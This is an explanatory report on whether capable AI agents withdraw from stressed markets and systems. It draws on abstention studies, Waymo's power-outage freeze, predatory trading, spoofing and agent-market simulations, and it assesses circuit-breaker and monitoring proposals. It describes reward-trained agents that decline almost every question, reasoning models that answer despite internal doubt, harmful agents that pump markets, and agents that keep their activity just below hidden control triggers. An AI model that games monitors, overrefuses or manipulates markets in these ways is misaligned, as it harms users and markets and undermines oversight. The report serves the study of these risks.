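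In tests, more capable language models haven't reliably abstained, or declined to answer, more often. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some questions left out key facts, some rested on a false premise, and others concerned events after the model's training. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about equally often. More accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions about recent events.

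Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two pairs of models that differed in reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and giving them more room to reason generally reduced abstention further. The comparison covers only two pairs, and the models date from the period of GPT-4o and o1, well behind those of late 2026. A small language model graded the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

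*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning training made abstention worse, partly because models kept reasoning after they had identified what information was missing. By contrast, when people answered an unanswerable question, it was often because they had made a specific assumption to fill the gap.

The main problem may be that models fail to abstain, rather than that they misjudge how likely they are to be right. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models give better calibrated estimates of their own accuracy when asked in the right way. In their own tests, reasoning models often gave a definite answer despite expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models recognise internally whether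 a problem is solvable but fail to decline unsolvable ones.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning trains a model not to decline when it rewards correct final answers and gives nothing for declining. Consistent with this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues followed a model through successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

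Changing incentives changes how often models decline, as we would expect if incentives are the cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* tested a reward for efficiently checking whether a task contains all the necessary information, which substantially improved abstention in four families of models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was unclear. The model also declined more reliably on two tests it hadn't seen in training. The same study found that neither larger models nor stronger reasoners were consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

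Training can also produce far too much restraint. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studied search agents, which look up information before answering. When training started from scratch, a reward of only 0.05 for declining produced an agent that declined 99.9% of the time. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is below 5%, and an untrained agent's chance is probably that low on many questions. The agent then stops trying to answer, so it never becomes good enough for answering to earn more than declining. The simple learners that pulled out of the simulated investment fund got stuck in a similar way. When the search agents started from worked examples, a larger reward for declining made their answers more reliable, but they also gave far fewer correct ones.

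There seems to be much less research on agents that can ask a person for help or hand over a task, but a fleet of driverless taxis is one real example.

### When Waymo's cars asked for help

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Waymo's driverless taxis froze during rides and disrupted traffic. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

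Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but occasionally a car asks for confirmation that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed some replies.

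A small increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, waits stay short. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has 600 others ahead of it and a 15-minute wait. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rule can work well in small outages, as Waymo reports this one did, and fail in a large one.

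The cars held back for different reasons at different points. A car that asked for confirmation was abstaining because it was unsure, but it waited a long time because there was too little capacity to answer requests. Later, when city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park. This outside rule applied regardless of how sure a car was.

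A car that stops in the road also blocks a lane, a kind of harm that a market maker doesn't cause when it cancels its offers. An analysis published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

It is less clear how much the cars added to the gridlock. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and says its delays contributed in some cases. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) says the frozen taxis caused traffic jams. Waymo has an interest in playing down its role, and its account gives the number of signals crossed but not the number of cars that got stuck.

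Many Waymo cars kept driving, as the 7,000 crossings show. Human drivers did too, with police directing traffic by hand at some junctions. But these accounts don't show that those that carried on drove worse than the cars that waited, so the case offers little support for claim (c), that the agents that remain are crude or misaligned.

This case doesn't directly test claim (b) either, because nobody compared more and less capable cars under the same rule. The caution came from confirmation checks that Waymo introduced early in its deployment, when it had less experience to rely on. Waymo is now revising those checks for a larger fleet and giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the update works, better-informed cars will stop less often, contrary to claim (b).

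## Would misaligned agents be among those that stay?

Some misaligned agents would stay in a stressed market because their goals give them no reason to leave, even if they notice the danger before anyone else. Crude agents, by contrast, stay because they don't notice it. A misaligned agent can also be very capable, so the link between capability and withdrawal in claim (b) may not hold for such agents.

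An agent may profit from the disorder that makes others leave. For example, if it sold 1,000 borrowed shares at $40 and a crash takes the price to $30, it gains $10,000.

The losses from an agent's trades may fall on someone other than its operator. Suppose the agent earns its operator a $1 fee on every trade, while each trade during a crash costs the customer $5 on average. The operator then gains if the agent keeps trading through the crash, even though the customer would be better off if it stopped.

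The agent may also have a goal that doesn't include avoiding losses. An agent whose only goal is to finish a purchase by 3 p.m. has no reason to stop when the price doubles, even if it predicted the rise.

A rule that responds to danger would make a crude agent more likely to stop. A better forecast would only help the agent that bet on a crash make more money from it. But an agent can be both crude and misaligned. The fund manager's selling program in 2010 ignored the price, which probably also conflicted with the fund's interest in getting a good price.

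A capable misaligned agent that risks its own money and gains nothing from disorder should still leave.

### When one agent can act for everyone

How much harm the remaining agents can do depends on how separate choices combine into an outcome, and sometimes one agent's choice is enough to determine it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. If each member relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good, because the member who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

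Suppose ten agents are considering a harmful step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. If all ten run on the same AI model and always make the same mistakes as each other, the chance that any of them acts is only 10%. Similarity between agents therefore reduces this risk, although it makes a sell-off worse.

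*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

It matters less in this situation than the conjecture suggests if careful agents leave. Suppose five careful agents each act wrongly with probability 0.02 and five careless ones with probability 0.2, all independently. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is 70%. If all the careful agents leave, it falls to 67%, because they can no longer make mistakes of their own. Their exit would raise the risk only if they could have stopped or reversed what the careless agents did.

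Other ways of reaching an outcome give different results.

| What sets the outcome | Example | Effect of careful agents leaving |
|---|---|---|
| The average valuation | Eighty careful agents and twenty crude ones value an asset | The price moves towards the crude valuation if careful agents leave in greater proportion |
| A majority vote | Six careful agents vote against three crude ones | Two departures change nothing, the third ties the vote and the fourth reverses it |
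| The best remaining bid | Three careful agents bid $99.98, $99.97 and $99.96 for one share, and a stub quote offers one cent | The first two departures cost the seller two cents, and the third costs almost $100 |
| Any one agent's decision | Five careful and five careless agents can each take a harmful step | The risk falls slightly |

The conjecture fits best where the highest remaining bid sets the price, as when shares traded at one cent in 2010. But a single careful bidder with enough money can prevent such a collapse, so the outcome depends more on whether all the careful bidders leave than on how many do.

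*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects any group of agents acting separately. An agent that knows others have the same opportunity can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In the ten-agent example, each would have to cut its error rate from 10% to about 1% to bring the group's risk back to 10%. This gives claim (b) some support when capability means understanding the situation, because the agents that understand the problem hold back while the others still act.

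Acting alone can also be good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that it usually is. The first trader to buy in a crash acts alone and may help to end the crash. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage agents from acting alone. In a market, it might discourage that buyer too.

### How leaving can restore cooperation

The best theoretical reply to the conjecture comes from models of voluntary participation. In these models, exploiters depend on other people's contributions, so they stop benefiting when the contributors leave.

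Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, study a game with three kinds of player. Cooperators pay 1 into a common pot, and defectors pay nothing. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally between all the cooperators and defectors in the group. Loners stay out and receive a fixed income σ. If a group has S participants and n of them cooperate, the payoffs are

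defector: rn / S

cooperator: rn / S − 1

loner: σ

Staying out is better than joining a group of defectors, who get nothing, but worse than joining a group of cooperators, who get r − 1 each.

With r = 3 and σ = 1, each defector in a group of five with three cooperators gets 1.80 and each cooperator gets 0.80. A player who puts 1 into the pot gets back only 0.60 from that contribution, so defecting always earns more. If everyone had to take part, they would all end up defecting and earning nothing.

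With the option to leave, the cooperators in this group would do better as loners, who earn 1. As more players stay out, the groups become smaller. In a group of two, a player who pays 1 into the pot gets back 3/2, so cooperating earns more than defecting. Cooperation spreads, participation becomes attractive again and groups grow. Defecting then earns more, and the cycle restarts. Semmann and colleagues later confirmed these cycles in an experiment, according to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*.

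This is a problem for claim (d), that the agents that remain determine the outcome. Defectors can dominate only for part of the cycle, because their success drives away the people they exploit, even if nobody identifies or punishes the defectors.

But Hauert and colleagues show that in a large, well-mixed population, the cycle leaves all three kinds of player earning σ on average in the long run, the same as if the game had never existed. When r is 2 or less, most players stay out for long periods, with only brief bursts of cooperation in between. Leaving prevents permanent exploitation, but the group still loses most of what it could have gained by cooperating.

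The result changes when players interact only with their neighbours on a grid. With σ = 1, cooperators survive if r is above 2 when players can opt out, but r must be at least about 3.9 when everyone has to take part. At low r, however, the average payoff on the grid can fall below what everyone would earn by staying out.

The reply applies to real markets only under three conditions. Someone who leaves needs a safe alternative, which a fund that has to sell its shares today doesn't have. The exploiters must depend on the people who leave, whereas a trader who has bet on a crash gains when bidders disappear. And there must be time for cooperation to recover, which takes many rounds of players copying more successful ones, while a market can crash in minutes. The model also can't test claim (b), because its players don't differ in ability.

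### Selling alongside a trader in trouble

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model capable traders who stay in a stressed market and make it worse. One large trader is in financial trouble and has to sell, and the other large traders know this. They sell at the same time, which pushes the price down further, and then buy back cheaply. The price in the model is

p = μ − λ(S − X)

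where μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the number of shares in existence, X is the number that large traders hold, and λ is the effect of one share on the price.

In their example, μ = 140, S = 40 and λ = 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each, so the price is 116. One has to sell everything and the other, the predator, sells too. The price falls to 100. The predator then buys 10 shares, its maximum, and the price recovers to 110.

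If the predator had kept its shares during the forced sale, the price would have fallen only to $108. Instead, it sells its 8 shares at an average of $108 and buys them back at an average of $104, gaining $32. The trader in trouble loses the same amount, because it gets an average of $108 a share instead of $112.

The predator is capable and has good reason to stay, since it profits by forecasting another trader's sales. It serves its owner well, but its goal conflicts with the market's need for buyers, so it counts as misaligned with the system. It withdraws as a buyer but keeps selling.

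Competition between predators limits the damage, because each wants to buy back before the others do. In examples based on Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formulas, where a third of the large traders are in trouble, the lowest price is 3.3 points below the eventual price when there are two predators. With eighteen predators who have the same total capacity, it is only 0.3 points below. If capable traders left and did not take part in the buying, the few that remained could therefore do more harm. That would support a version of claim (d) in which the remaining agents are capable and misaligned rather than crude.

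Whether these traders prey on the seller or rescue it depends on how much room they have to buy. Suppose there are two healthy traders and one in trouble. If each holds less than half of its maximum when the trouble starts, the healthy ones compete to buy at once, and the price rises. But traders who keep room in reserve give up profit in normal times. When traders in the model choose their own reserves, they keep too little to rule out predation.

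Predation can also spread distress. The lower price reduces the wealth of other traders who hold the asset, and those whose wealth falls below a minimum have to sell too. The expectation that several will fail makes it harder for each to survive.

The support from real markets is mostly anecdotal, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen acknowledge. They cite press allegations that firms sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, when it was failing in 1998. They also cite a study by Cai, who found that traders on a Chicago exchange exploited their knowledge of the fund's positions in Treasury bond futures.

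### False orders before the flash crash

The best-known misaligned trader in the 2010 flash crash is Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them.

According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao had a standard trading platform modified to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program kept them at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them. Many traders and automated systems take a large surplus of sell orders as a sign that the price is about to drop.

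The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on 6 May 2010 Sarao's program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in November 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

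In a settlement, Sarao admitted the CFTC's allegations, including that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. Regulators had earlier found that such an imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which contributed to the crash. Sarao's admission is much weaker than an admission that he caused the crash, and because he settled, no trial tested it.

Several economists doubt that he had much effect. Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They confirm that sell orders far from the best price built up during the hour before it, but they found little or no relationship between such orders and later prices. The economist Craig Pirrong points out in *A Matter of Magnitudes* that the CFTC's own outside expert calculated price effects of only a fraction of a tick. The steepest part of the fall was about 200 ticks (3%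 and then another 1.7%, according to the complaint).

Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out an indirect effect. If trading programs were looking for signals among the distant orders, the false orders could have led some traders to leave. In that case, a misaligned agent would have driven out the traders that paid attention to the order book, while a crude agent that ignored it would have stayed. In the economists' simulation, the risk of a flash crash depends on the number of fast traders taking other people's offers relative to the number of slower traders who trade on the asset's value. The price can crash because the slower traders leave.

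Sarao's spoofing program doesn't fit the conjecture, under which misaligned agents should have been taking over once the sharp fall began. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, and the complaint dates the fall from 2:41.

### How many harmful agents it takes

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, September 2026) measured how many harmful agents a simulated market can withstand. The agents exchange messages on a social network and trade for 30 days. Most follow programmed rules, and language models control only a few. In the main scenario, harmful agents buy an asset, promote it to others and then sell. A run counted as a collapse if the harmful messages spread widely and either the price became badly distorted or liquidity came under severe stress.

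In a society of 100 agents, the chance of collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them, or about five, were harmful. With 500 agents it took 3.4%, or 17, and with 2,000 it took 2.2%, or 44. Larger societies therefore collapsed at a smaller share of harmful agents but needed a larger number. The fitted relationship is

critical share ∝ N^(−0.222), so critical number ∝ N^(0.778)

where N is the total number of agents. By this rule, doubling the population lowers the critical share by about 14% and raises the critical number by about 71%.

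A fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger society. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this depended on how easy it was to trade by keeping total liquidity fixed, increasing it with the square root of the population, or increasing it in proportion to the population. Doubling the population lowered the severity score by 41% to 43% in all three cases. But they varied the liquidity rule only in runs where the number of harmful agents was fixed at three, five or eight. The fall in the critical share from 4.7% to 2.2% comes from runs with a single liquidity rule and might differ under another.

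Messages mattered more than market conditions in the main scenario. Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points. When harmful messages could reach only the harmful agents' direct contacts, the chance of collapse never reached 50% in the range tested. Hiding the market's reaction from the agents barely changed the critical share. The simulation therefore provides much more evidence about how misleading messages spread than about what happens when buyers leave.

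Spoofing required many more harmful agents. In a separate scenario with false orders, collapse went from rare to frequent when between 10% and 15% of agents were harmful. The definition of collapse was different, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

The researchers didn't test what happens when ordinary agents leave, but their figures suggest that departures could make collapse more likely. A society of 1,000 agents reaches a 50% chance of collapse with 30 harmful ones, so 20 would usually be too few. If 500 ordinary agents left, those 20 would make up 4% of the remaining 500, above the critical share of 3.4% for a society of that size. However, the agents who left would also stop passing on messages and buying the promoted asset. As in the game with loners, their exit could leave the harmful agents without the others they need to exploit.

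## What keeps capable agents in place, or limits the harm when they go?

Exchanges and regulators have tried several ways to keep traders bidding in a falling market. When those fail, they can stop all trading, supply the missing buyers themselves, or restrict the remaining traders. Most of the evidence comes from share markets. Proposals for AI agents of all kinds borrow from these remedies and are mostly untested.

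### Giving traders a reason to stay

Before the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges required some market makers to post both a bid and an ask at all times. The duty set no limit on the price, so stub quotes satisfied it. The SEC (2010) explained that market makers could use them to comply nominally when they didn't want to provide liquidity.

New rules ended this on 6 December 2010 by tying market makers' quotes to the best bid and ask on any exchange. Quotes had to be within 8% of those prices for most large shares, within 20% near the open and close, and within 30% for shares not covered by new trading pauses. For example, if the best bid for a large share is $40, a market maker under the 8% limit must bid at least $36.80, and must replace that bid once the market has moved more than 9.5% away from it. The SEC received no comments on the proposal, perhaps because firms expected such a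 loose limit to cost them little.

The limit also moves with the market. If a seller takes the last $40 bid and the next one is at $36.80, the market maker can post its new bid at $33.86. Ten such steps would take the price from $40 to about $17, even if every market maker obeyed the rule. The duty prevents a sudden drop to one cent but not a collapse, so markets also need rules that stop trading.

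A stricter duty would cost market makers more, and they would have to recover that cost in calm times. Suppose that bidding through a collapse costs a firm $50,000, and that this happens on one trading day in 250. The firm then needs to earn about $200 more on each ordinary day. If it trades 100,000 shares a day, its customers pay an extra 0.2 cents a share. Rivals without the duty can offer better prices and take the firm's ordinary business. The firm may then give up its official status, leaving the market with fewer committed bidders.

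An exchange can pay firms to accept a duty to keep bidding. Suppose it offers a fee discount worth $300 a day, or $75,000 a year, and withdraws it from any firm that stops bidding. If staying through a collapse would cost a firm $50,000, it stays, because leaving would cost it $75,000 over the following year. If staying would cost $100,000, it leaves. A fixed payment is therefore least effective in the worst crashes. The record of such arrangements is mixed. Designated market makers in Toronto filled the gap when voluntary ones withdrew together, but those in Paris switched to selling when many shares fell at once.

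Cespa and Vives give a reason to pay dealers to stay in the market rather than just compel them. In their model, total welfare rises with the share of dealers who are always in the market, provided the market has only one equilibrium. But the gains go to the investors who need to shed risk, and the dealers may lose. Those investors could, in principle, compensate the dealers and still be better off.

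A clearer view of other people's orders also raises total welfare in this model, though it doesn't always make trading cheaper. As orders become easier to see, total illiquidity in the second round of trading first falls and then rises.

Missing information seems to keep real buyers away. Cespa and Vives recount that on 24 August 2015, when trading pauses made some funds hard to value, the gap between two S&P 500 funds whose prices normally move together reached $21. A single public feed of trades from every exchange would help in ordinary conditions, but it can't provide a price for a share that has stopped trading.

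### Stopping everyone together

A month after the flash crash, the SEC (2010) approved five-minute-window pauses, which stopped trading in certain shares if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes. These developed into a system called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which regulators approved as a trial in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. It prevents trades outside a band around the recent price:

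price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the percentage is 5% for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the width of the band for such shares doubles.

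If the lowest offer falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". Trading then stops for five minutes unless, within 15 seconds, traders buy everything on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. The imbalance therefore cleared within seconds in roughly nine cases out of ten.

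The bands prevent a one-cent trade in a $25 share, whoever is left in the market. But they stop sudden jumps much better than gradual slides. A share that falls by 1% every minute stays within about 3.5% of its reference price, because the reference price is an average that falls too. The share can therefore lose 45% in an hour without reaching a 5% band. This is also why the pause never started in the simulated false-headline crashes.

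The system does record something close to missing buyers. In a "straddle state", the best bid has dropped below the lower band while the best offer is still inside it, so anyone who needs to sell at once has no usable bid. Under the LULD Plan, the share's main exchange may, but need not, pause trading if the share is then trading abnormally. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, an average of over 4,000 a day. The Operating Committee considers them much less significant than pauses, and they happen so often that they would be of little use as a warning by themselves.

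The bands also don't apply overnight, when some retail customers' AI agents may be trading. Exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December 2026. In May the LULD Operating Committee said it would soon propose bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

If a market is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, anyone who needs cash quickly has to sell before the halt or wait until it ends. Economists call the resulting pull towards the threshold the magnet effect.

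*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of a market-wide halt. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading increases as the price nears the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supports these predictions. In an MIT Sloan article, Chen recommends setting the threshold according to the market's underlying volatility, because one that is too tight could backfire.

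China's experience in January 2016 fits that warning. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. Within four trading days, the market had reached both thresholds twice and lost more than 10%, and the authorities suspended the rule. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that price limits pulled individual shares more strongly as the market-wide halt came closer, with a sixfold increase on one measure. But the result comes from a small group of shares that hit their upper limits, so it is weak evidence about panic selling.

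*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 trading interruptions on two major European exchanges and found no such pull. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. This held whether or not the exchange had disclosed its limits. These interruptions typically stop trading in one share for a few minutes, so a seller loses much less by waiting than in a halt that closes a whole market for the day.

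On four days in March 2020, the American stock market fell far enough to trigger a 15-minute halt across all exchanges. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold. Both could be right if buyers were also holding back, since each sale moves the price further when there are fewer bids. In that case, the approaching halt would have caused some buyers to withdraw.

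There is better evidence that the halts brought buyers back. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that spreads and volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and the halts supported purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest. On three of the four days, the market then stayed near the 7% threshold for most of the day, but on 16 March it later fell almost twice as far.

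Halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price might weaken the magnet effect, as it does in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that halts will work as well against AI, which could anticipate them and get around them by acting in other markets. They don't test this, but the magnet effect already depends on traders looking ahead, so an agent that is better at forecasting a halt has more reason to leave early. In the minutes before it starts, a halt could therefore make withdrawal rise more sharply with capability, the pattern described in claim (b).

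### Replacing the missing buyers

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to provide liquidity automatically in a crisis. Central banks usually prefer to decide case by case, but Danielsson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* that this could be too slow, because a bank's AI might act before its chief executive can answer the central bank's call.

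The central bank's promise to buy is meant to discourage runs as well as repair the damage. Suppose an AI agent would sell at 95 and buy back at 80 if it expected enough others to sell too. If the central bank has promised to buy at 90, the agent can make at most 5. If trading costs 6, it has no reason to start.

Danielsson and Uthemann's equations don't include such a facility, but we can add one. In their model, an institution pays c to stay and receives b if there is no crisis. Suppose the facility repays g to institutions that stay through a crisis. The resilience that the system needs to survive then changes from c/b to

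θ* = (c − g) / (b − g)

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.50 without a facility and 0.33 when g = 0.5. A system with a resilience of 0.40 would survive with the facility but not without it, and the central bank would pay nothing because there would be no crisis.

The drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. If institutions borrow more because they expect the repayment, the system's resilience might fall from 0.40 to 0.30. It would then have a crisis despite the facility, and the central bank would have to pay. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal doesn't address this. A central bank could charge for access in calm times or offer a lower price, but a lower price also gives less protection.

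An automatic facility would also be a crude agent, because it would buy at 90 whatever the news. If the asset is worth only 70, informed traders will sell to the central bank, which will lose 20 on each unit. The facility would keep the market open by moving the losses from adverse selection to the public.

### Restricting the agents that remain

Controls outside an AI model work even when the model's judgement is poor. In simulations, freezing orders and ending an agent's trading after a set loss greatly reduced the fall after a false headline. The US SEC applied a similar idea to brokers in 2010, when it required them to have risk controls and effectively stopped them from giving customers unfiltered access to exchanges.

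But a loss limit can also remove buyers who would slow a fall in prices. Suppose a careful agent thinks a share is worth $100 and buys it at $90. If the price falls to $87, the agent has lost 3.3%, so a 3% limit ends its trading just as the share becomes cheaper. An agent that sold short at the start has made a profit and can continue selling. A limit on how fast agents can sell would avoid this, but it would also keep owners who urgently need cash from selling quickly.

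Other proposals target speed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests very small taxes on dealings between agents, to discourage floods of messages and reduce the risk of flash crashes. It acknowledges drawbacks. One is that the tax could fall mainly on careful agents. If each message costs 0.1 cents, a market maker that revises its quotes 50 times per trade pays 5 cents a trade, while a crude seller that sends one order without revising it pays 0.1 cents. Canada's 2012 message fees had a similar trade-off, helping large institutions but apparently making smaller trades more expensive.

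Reid and colleagues recommend a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The delay slows feedback between agents and gives people time to respond. But it also slows order cancellations, so market makers might widen their spreads or leave earlier.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single system. They propose that these agents deal with one another in a controlled market with automatic circuit breakers. The triggers include high volatility, a rapid rise in transactions, a group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and a surge in newly created tools. The breakers would first raise charges or set rate limits for particular agents, and could go on to pause all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume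 after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

Most of these triggers respond to a burst of activity, but a market's activity falls when agents withdraw. Suppose eighty careful agents and twenty crude ones each make ten transactions an hour, or 1,000 in total. Over a month, sixty of the careful agents leave. The total drops to 400 an hour, so a limit on transactions has no effect, while the crude agents' share rises from 20% to 50%. The trigger for resource shares might detect this, but only if someone had already identified the crude agents as a group.

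Tomašev and colleagues propose a remedy for the slow loss of careful agents. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. If a careful agent needs $10 for a job, a careless one needs $9 and customers can't tell them apart, the careful agents will gradually leave. A safety certificate would keep them if customers paid at least $1 more for it. Agents could also put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. These measures reduce the incentive to leave, so they could help even if nobody noticed agents leaving.

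Tomašev and colleagues also want to hide the exact triggers from the agents, since advanced agents would otherwise keep their activity just below the triggers. But secrecy could drive away honest agents. In 2010 some firms stopped buying partly because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel, and the SEC later required exchanges to clarify this in advance. A buyer may be just as reluctant to enter a market where a secret rule could freeze its position.

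Reid and colleagues group their controls by who can apply them. An organisation can put hard limits on its own agents, though the right level is hard to choose. On a shared platform, the operator can monitor all the agents together and slow or pause them. It can also add a cooling-off period before transactions become final, so people have time to reverse a crude agent's decision. On the open internet, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms. Nobody has brought the operators together to design a joint halt, and it is unclear whether an operator that started one would have legal protection.

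| Proposal | What it responds to | Would it catch a sudden burst? | Would it catch a slow change in who is active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (Tomašev and colleagues) | Sharp rises in activity or volatility; abnormal shares of resources | Yes | Only through resource shares |
| Trend monitoring (Tomašev and colleagues) | Gradual growth in what agents can do together | Not its purpose | Possibly, if it also tracked departures |
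| Limits on each agent (Reid and colleagues) | One agent's actions, resource use or tool use | Yes, for that agent | No |
| Platform-wide monitoring (Reid and colleagues) | Many agents making the same move, such as switching supplier | Yes | Not if agents leave one by one |
| Regular retesting (Reid and colleagues) | Changes in the conditions an agent works in | No | Yes, at the next test, if the test reflects who is still active |

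Retesting comes closest to detecting a slow change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of others and, six months later, is competing with dozens. The test could also become out of date if most of the careful agents left. But retesting would show only how one organisation's agent copes with the change, and wouldn't bring back the agents that had left.

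A platform could measure withdrawal more directly by comparing the number of independent agents offering to deal, and the amounts they offer, with the usual figures for that time of day. It would need reliable identities to tell which agents are independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If many agents share an owner, a steady count of agents could hide the loss of most of the independent ones. The platform would also have to check that offers were usable, or an agent could count as active by posting an offer nobody would accept, such as a one-cent bid.
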